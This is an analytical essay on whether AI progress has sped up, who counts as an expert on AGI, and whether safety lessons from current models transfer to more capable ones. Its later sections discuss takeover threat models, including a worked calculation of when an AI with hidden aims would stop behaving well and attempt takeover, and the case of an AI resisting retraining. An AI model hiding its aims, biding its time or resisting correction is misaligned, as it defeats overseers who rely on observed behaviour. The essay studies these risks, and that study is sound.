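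Astra looks unremarkable partly because the trend is so steep. Before 2025, most leading models answered almost immediately. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the record among non-reasoning models had been rising by about 6 points a year, less than half the later rate. If that slower trend had continued, it would have reached about 145 by September 2026, and Astra would be more than three years ahead of it, rather than six weeks ahead of the current trend.

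Reasoning models also began with a modest jump. The first to set a record, o1-mini, was about seven and a half months ahead of the non-reasoning trend. By December 2024 its larger successor, o1, was nearly 16 months ahead. This is the clearest jump on the index in recent years, and unlike after the 2008 jump in computer chess, progress did not pause while the trend caught up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted four measures of AI capability. The researchers fitted each curve to early models, predicted the results of later ones, then added data and repeated the process. On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast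 as the others.

Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so progress may not have simply moved from one straight line to another. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It used unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to check.

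The date of the change is uncertain too. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Either something besides reasoning models contributed or, more likely, the data are too sparse to date the change to within a few months. In the same analysis, progress on METR's tests of task length sped up by 40% in October 2024.

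A change in the rate of progress can matter more than a sudden jump. The superconductor on the AI Impacts list belonged to a family of materials that researchers had discovered the year before. The first member of the family was only 26 years ahead of the trend, so someone who looked only at that discovery would have missed most of the change. The second was 140 years ahead, and over the same period the yearly rise in the highest working temperature went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7.

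GPT-4 may have been an earlier jump. It scored 126 on the index, 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later as a cheaper model. That gap is about two years of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. GPT-4 then led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. But Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so nobody can tell whether GPT-4 broke from a trend or continued a steep one.

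The change in 2024 is also a partial test of approximate continuity, which allows jumps over time but not relative to inputs. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) discusses the first update to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and 30 countries support. According to the article, the gains from reasoning models came largely without larger training runs, so capability did jump relative to the size of training runs. But developers were also using more computation for each answer and for the later stages of training, and hiring more researchers. If all of these count as inputs, the gain looks more gradual, though nobody seems to have measured them together.

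AI may now be increasing research effort quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If research effort is rising quickly, the trend should start to bend upwards again unless further progress is getting harder just as fast. The score of 173 could be an early sign of this, but it is a single result.

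### Tests that run out

A jump can go unnoticed if the tests are too easy. Bengio and colleagues report that, on METR's tests, the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. By February 2026, it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May.

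METR says that its current tasks can't give reliable results above 16 hours. It needs tasks that models sometimes fail, and it has too few very long ones. A model that could manage 20 hours of work might therefore get similar results to one that could manage 200. METR would then miss a tenfold jump, equal to more than a year of progress at a doubling every 131 days.

Other tests have the same problem. GPT-5.2 was a leading model in December 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score is now 100%. The test can show that models passed the level of its problems less than a year later, but it can't measure how far beyond that level they are.

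An index that combines many tests is less exposed to this because it can add harder tests as models near the top scores on old ones. But new tests have to overlap with old ones for the scores to be comparable, and an index can only be as broad as the tests that exist. Steady progress on it is good evidence that there has been no large general jump in the skills it covers, but much weaker evidence about skills that nobody tests or that developers test only in private.

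### Jumps in single skills

Cybersecurity is the most important example of a single skill that seems to have improved unusually fast. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the newest models had exceeded the institute's own trends for autonomous cyber ability. OpenAI called Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and classed it as the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

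OpenAI's test results support this to some extent. On a test of taking software apart without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier. With four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. On another test, of exploiting security flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%.

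These figures do not show how many years of progress the jump represents, because they come without a longer record for comparison. Astra also costs two and a half times as much as Sol, so part of the difference comes from comparing two classes of model. But Astra was only 6 points ahead of Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, so cyber ability seems to have improved considerably more than general ability over the same eight weeks.

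An even sharper jump came in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September, scored 27.6%, and Astra scored 29.8%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that its skill extended to tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

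Fable 5.2 did not leap ahead at everything. Its score on a demanding programming test rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, and it came second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. Shah and colleagues think developers can tolerate a surprise this narrow. Still, anyone who judged from October's best general-purpose models how soon such a model could run a robot would have been badly wrong.

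## Who has relevant experience of a technology that does not exist yet

AI has so far improved quickly but without a large general jump, so people who worked with one generation of frontier models have usually known a good deal about the next. How much that experience helps with AGI depends on the question. An engineer can be very good at training models without knowing much about how they fail, and can understand both without having any idea when AGI will arrive.

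### Four kinds of knowledge

Engineers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know how to build current systems. They have learned, largely by trial and error, which data improve a model and which settings ruin a training run. Other people at these companies, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and universities specialise in how the systems fail. Some of them have spent years provoking models into bad behaviour without ever training a large one.

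Theorists such as Good and Yudkowsky, and economists who model automated research, have tried to reason about AGI directly. Nuclear engineers, air-accident investigators and the staff of high-security virus laboratories have experience with other technologies that can kill many people. They tend to know how warnings get lost inside an organisation and how safety rules erode when nothing has gone wrong for years, though most of them know little about neural networks.

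Premise 4, the claim that only direct experience is relevant, would rule out all these people, but it is only partly right. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002), a sociology paper, distinguishes contributory expertise (enough skill to contribute to a field) from interactional expertise (enough to hold an interesting conversation with people who contribute). Managers, regulators and specialist journalists often have only interactional expertise.

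Interactional expertise can be surprisingly deep. According to *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), Collins, a sociologist, spent nearly a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He then passed as one of them when judges compared written answers, although the test banned mathematical questions. But he had practitioners to learn from, and Collins and Evans suspect that people who can only talk about a practice would gradually lose their expertise without regular contact with practitioners.

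By these definitions, nobody has contributory expertise in AGI, because nobody has built or run one, and nobody has interactional expertise, because there are no practitioners to talk to. A theorist who has thought about AGI for twenty years is an expert in the theory rather than in AGI itself.

However, the theory does not support premise 4. Its best-known example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose hills received radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. They had never dealt with fallout from Chernobyl, but they had the adjacent experience that was needed. They knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the fells, and they had farmed beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans conclude that in some respects the farmers knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen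 to them.

Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority on technical decisions outside their own specialism. On this view, a physicist with a Nobel prize has no more authority on neural networks than an ordinary citizen. The same applies to a neural-network engineer who predicts how governments would respond to AGI.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

Experience produces good judgement only under certain conditions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to identify them. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others with excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

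Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick individual stocks fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it.

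Experience may also fail to cover the case at hand. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who face a blaze in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. They may have decades of practice, but none with this kind of fire. Many professionals have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that look similar. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the expert nor the audience can easily tell where the skill stops, and the expert's confidence is a poor guide.

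Feedback differs a great deal among the groups who might claim to know something about AGI.

| Knowledge of | Who has it | How soon they learn that they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building current systems | Engineers at AI companies | Hours to months |
| How current systems fail | METR, the UK AI Security Institute, company testers | Days, for failures that their tests can provoke |
| AGI in theory | Theorists and some economists | Often not before AGI exists |
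| Other dangerous technologies | Nuclear engineers, accident investigators | Sometimes years, but from real accidents |

People whose work is most directly about AGI get the least feedback. Engineers are among those who get the most, but it is about current systems, so they have probably developed good intuitions about whether a training run is going wrong. They may feel just as confident in their hunches about whether an AGI would deceive its makers, but those hunches have had no comparable test.

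These conditions apply to hunches. People facing a new technology can also measure and calculate, and two cases from nuclear history show that this can work well or fail badly.

### The first reactor

Before December 1942, nobody had built a working nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago wanted to build one out of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether this chain reaction continues depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies out. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows.

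The team had experience only with subcritical piles. According to EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction*, the team built thirty preliminary ones. The physicists put a source of neutrons at the base of a small pile and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out further up. They used this to calculate *k* for a much larger pile of the same design, which would lose fewer neutrons through its surface. An early design gave 0.87, which meant that no pile of that kind could work, however large. By July 1942, with purer materials, the figure had risen to just above 1.

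They could also watch the real pile approach the threshold as they built it. In a subcritical pile, each neutron from the source leads to *k* more in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and so on. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

A pile multiplies its source tenfold when *k* is 0.9, a hundredfold when it is 0.99 and a thousandfold when it is 0.999. The neutron count rises so sharply near the threshold that the remaining distance is hard to judge from the count. But the inverse of the multiplication, 1 − *k*, falls steadily towards zero. If ten more layers of graphite and uranium reduced it from 0.10 to 0.06, for example, about fifteen more would bring it to zero. Fermi's team plotted a version of this quantity adjusted for the pile's shape, and used it to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself.

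The prediction mattered because the earlier estimates were wrong. Atomic Archive's copy of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, explains that the small piles had given values of *k* that were too low, so the big pile became critical when it was only partly complete. The error was dangerous because a team that trusted its early figures could have gone on adding uranium past the critical point. The physicists took measurements during assembly partly to prevent this.

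With all its neutron absorbers removed, the finished structure had a *k* of about 1.0006. If every neutron had appeared at the instant of fission, that small excess would have doubled the reaction every second or two. But physicists had discovered in 1939 that a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds or minutes late. While *k* stays very close to 1, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so it doubled only every minute or two, which left plenty of time to push a control rod back in.

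The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that the scientists still could not be certain of controlling the reaction. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Fermi was so confident that he sent everyone to lunch when the pile was almost critical. Kahneman and Klein would not have accepted his confidence as evidence, but his colleagues also had a curve they could check for themselves, which was better evidence.

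### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands, American personnel and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died some months later.

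The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily and adds to the explosion. The designers had counted on that. But about 60% of the lithium was lithium-7, which they had treated as almost inert. A fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 too, producing tritium and a neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion reaction, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

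By the standard of premise 4, these designers were among the best-qualified people on Earth, because Los Alamos had exploded the first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. But that bomb's fuel was liquid deuterium, another form of hydrogen, with no lithium in it. Whether they had direct experience of "the thing itself" depends on whether the thing was any hydrogen bomb or only one with lithium in it. Fermi's team had no direct experience and predicted much better.

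### Why adjacent experience was enough in only one case

Fermi's small piles had the same materials and reactions as the large one. The neutrons behaved the same when *k* was 0.99 as when it was 1.0006. The consequences changed a great deal at the threshold, but the quantity the team was measuring passed smoothly through it. The lithium-7 reaction, by contrast, requires very fast neutrons. These were abundant inside the bomb, and the designers' earlier work had not shown them what lithium-7 would do there.

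Fermi's team could also build one layer at a time and stop. Its estimate of *k* was wrong, and the next measurement corrected it. A bomb's designers can't check their calculations this way, because a bomb can't go off by only 5%.

Adjacent experience was still useful at Los Alamos. Physicists could have measured the missing reaction in a laboratory by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7, without exploding anything. The designers lacked this one piece of adjacent experience and didn't know they needed it. As with the Comet airliner, nearly everything else in their calculations was right, but one wrong assumption was enough to make their prediction wrong.

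People can argue about such a case before anyone knows the answer. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave observatories with arms 4 kilometres long. LIGO's physicists had learned about unwanted noise from a prototype with 40-metre arms. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. He called this engineering. In the exchange that followed, which Collins and Evans reproduce, Collins asked whether the prototype had run with power recycling, a way of reusing laser light that the large machines would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring noise of its own, but he insisted that this would be "technical noise" and not a fundamental obstacle.

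Barish was right that there was no fundamental obstacle. LIGO reached its design sensitivity in 2005, after several years of tracking down sources of noise, and a rebuilt version detected gravitational waves in 2015. The physicists knew from the prototype that the machine could work, but they couldn't tell from it which problems they would run into along the way.

The reactor and the bomb are a success and a failure chosen with hindsight, so they don't show how often adjacent experience is enough. But they suggest two questions for anyone who claims that experience with frontier models applies to AGI: which quantity stays the same in both, and can anyone check it in small steps along the way? AI developers can imitate Fermi by testing a model repeatedly during training, but this helps only if the tests track the ability that matters. The next section covers whether current safety methods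 would meet these conditions.

### Whether building AI gives skill at forecasting it

Ernest Rutherford showed in 1911 that atoms have a nucleus, and probably nobody alive in 1933 had more experience with nuclei. That year he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from them as "moonshine". Invention & Technology points out that Fermi's reactor was running within a decade. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he did not foresee the discovery of fission in 1938.

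Forecasts of this kind don't meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition. The two cite a large study by Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' long-term predictions about politics and economics and found them no more accurate than those of people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein think such long-term prediction is close to impossible. AI progress may be somewhat more regular than political history, because measures such as Epoch AI's index have followed fairly steady trends. These trends give some hope of predicting next year's models, but they don't establish which score would count as AGI.

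The evidence on AI forecasts is thin, and one well-known piece of it is faulty. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It concluded that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from past predictions that had already failed, and that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than whether an expert had made it, and several people appeared in both groups.

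So the 95 predictions don't rule out that experts predict AGI better than other people, but they don't show that experts predict it well, since many of the predicted dates have passed without AGI.

AI Impacts has also run surveys in which it asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by the dates below.

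| Survey | Machines better at every task | All jobs automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers were right to revise their forecasts in response to news. But they published at the leading AI conferences, and ChatGPT would not have surprised them so much if they had already understood how quickly language models were improving.

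The exact dates deserve little weight. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts kept its main questions much the same from one survey to the next, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than any of the dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions but usually no background in AI. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In June 2026 it reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If AGI comes by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

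The median estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it isn't the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, although people sometimes quote it that way. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 80% and the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%.

The three-year gap between the groups is tiny for a forecast of this kind, so working in AI seems to have made very little difference to the typical answer. The superforecasters may have learned what the experts know, or neither group may know much that helps predict the date. Both groups could also be making the same error, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert underestimates progress.

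Expertise has helped a little on shorter-term questions. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but they had also thought it very unlikely.

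Experts can also differ enormously. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which a person had already solved) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. Even if it holds up, one result can't show that the sceptical quarter were bad forecasters, since things with a 30% chance happen quite often, but it would have come about fourteen years before the deadline.

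Sarma and colleagues conclude that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that nobody has evidence for how much weight to give each group. That seems right for predicting when AGI will arrive, but the Olympiad result slightly favours the researchers for predicting what next year's models will do.

### Authority about systems, dates and risks

Experience of building AI doesn't seem to tell people how dangerous AGI would be, because the people with the most experience disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all helped to develop the same methods, but LeCun thinks the other two are badly wrong about the danger. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and what risks it would pose.

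Koçak and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in their study of the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. The guests of one podcast may not be typical, but the result is consistent with fractionated expertise. People who work on AI can and do check each other's claims about present systems, so those disagreements tend to get settled.

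It therefore makes sense to defer to engineers about how current models work, and to testers about how they fail, as one would defer to Rutherford about the nucleus. Their claims about when AGI will arrive deserve much less deference, and their claims about risk fall somewhere in between. Engineers and testers have evidence on how likely a model is to resist correction, because that depends partly on how models work. But a former nuclear regulator may well know more than either about how likely governments are to notice a danger in time, or companies to stop.

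If nobody can forecast the date of AGI well, that is a reason to defer less to insiders, but it is an equally good reason to doubt outsiders, such as a sociologist who is sure AGI is a century away.

### Insiders' access and interests

People inside AI companies do have an advantage in predicting when AGI will arrive, because they see models before anyone else. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution, for example, came from a model the public couldn't use. Insiders also know which experiments have failed and how much AI is speeding up their own research.

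This advantage shrinks the further away AGI is. Suppose a company's internal models are six months ahead of the ones it sells. If AGI is two years away, the company's staff can already see a quarter of the way there. If AGI is coming in 2050, they can see about 2% of the way, and their view of the rest is not obviously better than anyone else's. So insiders' evidence is most useful if they are right that AGI is near, but outsiders can't assume they are.

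But insiders have much to gain from being believed. Large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. Some people take the spending as independent evidence, since companies don't usually risk such sums on things they doubt. Sarma and colleagues reply that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending support each other and shouldn't count as separate evidence. A company might also invest without expecting AGI soon, because it would be ruined if a competitor got there first.

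A developer's forecast is partly a plan, and it can help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip makers then adopted it as a schedule, because any company that fell behind it would lose to those that kept up. A chief executive who announces a date for AGI may similarly attract the money and staff that bring it closer. The announcement is worth watching for that effect, rather than for the accuracy expected of a disinterested estimate.

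Commercial interest can affect evidence as well as opinions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in a public ranking, where it stood in for a model that behaved quite differently. Both episodes are good reasons to want someone else to repeat the companies' other results, though neither shows that those results are false.

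Some insiders are more credible because they have spoken or acted against their own interest, as Hinton did when he left Google. Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" is harder to judge. It could slow down his own company, which suggests that he means it, but warning that a product may be dangerously powerful is also a way of advertising it.

An insider's most useful contribution is probably an observation that someone outside the company could check. METR or the UK AI Security Institute can test a claim about how a system works, such as "Our new model finished this task without help," if the company gives them access. The same insider may sound just as authoritative when predicting that AGI is two years away, but nobody can test that prediction for two years.

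## Whether lessons from current AI carry over to AGI

Fermi's team could predict how a full-sized reactor would behave because the quantity it measured in small piles meant the same thing in a large one, and because it could check its predictions as it added each layer. AI developers hope to do something similar by studying each generation of models before they build the next. Whether that works for AGI depends on transfer, or how well lessons from one system hold for another. People often argue about transfer as though it depended only on whether progress is continuous.

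### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI used to expect AGI to come at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) instead describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

According to OpenAI, if AGI comes as a sudden break, developers can only practice for it by treating present systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. The company says it did this with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared malicious uses of the full one, which it held back until November. If AGI is instead one system in a series, OpenAI says, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, including from how people use and misuse it. It calls this policy iterative deployment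 and writes that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

According to OpenAI, people who expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break thought the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was bad for AGI safety, while those who expected a series of systems thought it was a chance to learn.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes both examples in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to release all of GPT-2 at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. By holding it back, OpenAI could find out while it was still able to turn the model off. This is close to the purpose of iterative deployment, so GPT-2 is an odd example of the alternative. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a rush of spending on AI, bring OpenAI capital and attention, and help turn it into a product company. Whether those effects were good or bad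 doesn't depend on whether AI progress is continuous. He seems right about this, and it complicates OpenAI's case, because a release can teach developers something and also leave them less time to apply it.

OpenAI is less confident in its statement than in its slogan about deployment. It warns against assuming that current training will produce well-behaved models by default, and describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model becomes too risky to release normally, OpenAI says it may restrict the model to trusted users or release only things the model has made. But it offers no general way to tell when an old lesson no longer applies.

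### What DeepMind gains from continuity

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on a similar assumption, but theirs is about general capability relative to inputs, while OpenAI's statement is about usefulness. The difference matters because a model can become much more dangerous without becoming much more useful to customers.

Approximate continuity lets Shah and colleagues work in stages instead of preparing for every level of AI ability at once. They can test their defences on existing systems and hope to notice mistaken assumptions while the consequences are still mild.

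Even if capability grows continuously, a defence can fail abruptly. A fawn grows smoothly, but a 1.5-metre fence may go from always holding it to hardly ever holding it within a few weeks. Counting escapes would give the farmer no warning, but measuring how high the fawn can jump would, provided it jumps as high as it can while the farmer is watching.

### MIRI's reply to OpenAI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* in a series of essays that speak only for their individual authors. The essay first objects to OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and it expects the transformation to begin within a few years. The essay points out that change can be predictable but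 still unsafe if people can predict upheaval. It suggests that OpenAI may have confused "continuous" with "slow and gradual", and accuses the company of doublespeak.

That accusation goes a little too far, because OpenAI said the transformation would start within a few years, not that it would finish. But iterative deployment needs time between one system and the next, and continuous progress doesn't guarantee that time.

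The second complaint in MIRI's essay is about OpenAI's claim that it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The essay replies that scientists also use what they already know to make predictions, and that nobody is obliged to run an experiment that will probably kill everyone. It applies the principle that more intelligent minds have a large advantage over less intelligent ones, citing the many large animals that went extinct around the time humans reached their regions. It also compares OpenAI's talk of uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which stressed how much scientists did not know. The comparison is rather harsh, since OpenAI admits that AI could cause an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", but uncertainty about a danger is at least as good a reason to wait as to proceed.

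The third complaint bears most directly on whether lessons from current AI carry over to AGI. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence, though it says this is "not yet proven". Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to solve the alignment problem or to cause a catastrophe. If causing a catastrophe takes less capability than solving alignment, the plan could be fatal even if every earlier stage had gone well.

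The essay also implies that two of OpenAI's claims conflict. OpenAI cites a 2022 experiment, in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries, as a safety method that improves as models do. A year after that experiment, OpenAI announced that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence because they rely on human supervision. The claims conflict less than the essay implies, since the AI-written criticism was meant to extend human supervision. Whether it would extend it far enough is still unknown.

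### Before and After

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Before, when AI could not defeat humanity if it tried, from After, when it could. Their argument about transfer goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can safely test a method of aligning AI only Before, because a serious failure After would leave nobody to learn from it.
2. The method has to work After.
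3. After differs from Before in ways that could make the method fail, above all because an AI then has a real opportunity to take over.
4. So the method has to work the first time it matters, in conditions where nobody could test it. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Engineers often fail at this even when they understand their machines far better than anyone understands AI.
6. So a method that relies on anything like present understanding will probably fail. (From 4 and 5.)

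None of these premises requires a sudden jump in capability. When critics reply that AI will improve gradually, Yudkowsky answers that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". Similarly, a traveller who goes from a country where a mushroom is safe to one where a poisonous lookalike grows has to tell the two apart, however slow the journey is.

The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but usually can't repair in space. Yudkowsky develops the comparison in his 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness,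 and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew all the relevant physics. The probe would have failed much sooner without that knowledge, but the knowledge wasn't enough to get it into orbit.

His other example is the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in 1982 to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Yudkowsky concludes that a mistake can break the means of fixing mistakes. An AI that learned to resist retraining would be a similar case.

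These examples show that transfer can fail, but not how often. Other probes have reached Mars, and most nuclear reactors don't explode. *IABIED Book Review* reports a further objection, that neural networks tolerate faults much better than rockets do. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, whereas a rocket with two parts swapped would probably fail at once. But this is evidence that networks tolerate accidental damage, and it is only weak evidence about whether a network's aims will stay the same when its situation changes.

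### The mock dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to explain why the situation matters. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he would abuse the position. If Bob behaves well, that tells you little, because the townspeople are watching and can still overrule him. You also don't know whether he would order the army to intimidate parliament, because he has had no chance to do so.

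The test fails because you can only make it safe by leaving out the power you want to know about. The problem may be worse for an AI, because a superintelligence may think quite differently from the weaker AI that developers tested, whereas Bob will be much the same person after his promotion. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, but they would need to know whether it believed them.

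A little arithmetic shows how a smooth rise in power could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI has aims of its own, would gain *G* by taking over and would lose *L* if it tried and failed. If its chance of success is *p*, trying is worth it only when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If an AI would lose three times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, it should wait until *p*, its probability of success, passes 75%. If *p* starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, the AI will behave perfectly for more than six years and then try to take over, so its good behaviour during those years would not show that it was safe.

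This calculation makes some large assumptions. The AI must have stable aims and keep them hidden, judge its own chances accurately, and never be tempted by anything smaller than taking over. Critics of the book doubt that a real AI would meet all these conditions.

### Barak's many generations

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, answers the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to draw a sharp line between current AI and superintelligence. He expects a long series of systems, whose various skills will pass human level at different times. He also expects people to get better at defending themselves and at studying AI as they use more powerful AI.

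Barak extends the story to many generations of Bobs, who start as interns and go on to become senior staff. One might later become the real mayor of a town, and a successor might run a province. To surprise everyone at the end, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while being imperfect at everything else, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He expects failures to get larger from one generation to the next, so if there is a catastrophe, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

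The point about perfection is somewhat persuasive. If an AI had 500 opportunities to give itself away, with an independent 1% chance each time, its chance of never doing so would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But the opportunities would not really be independent, because copies of a model share its strengths as well as its weaknesses. A model that can keep a secret in one conversation can probably keep it in most others.

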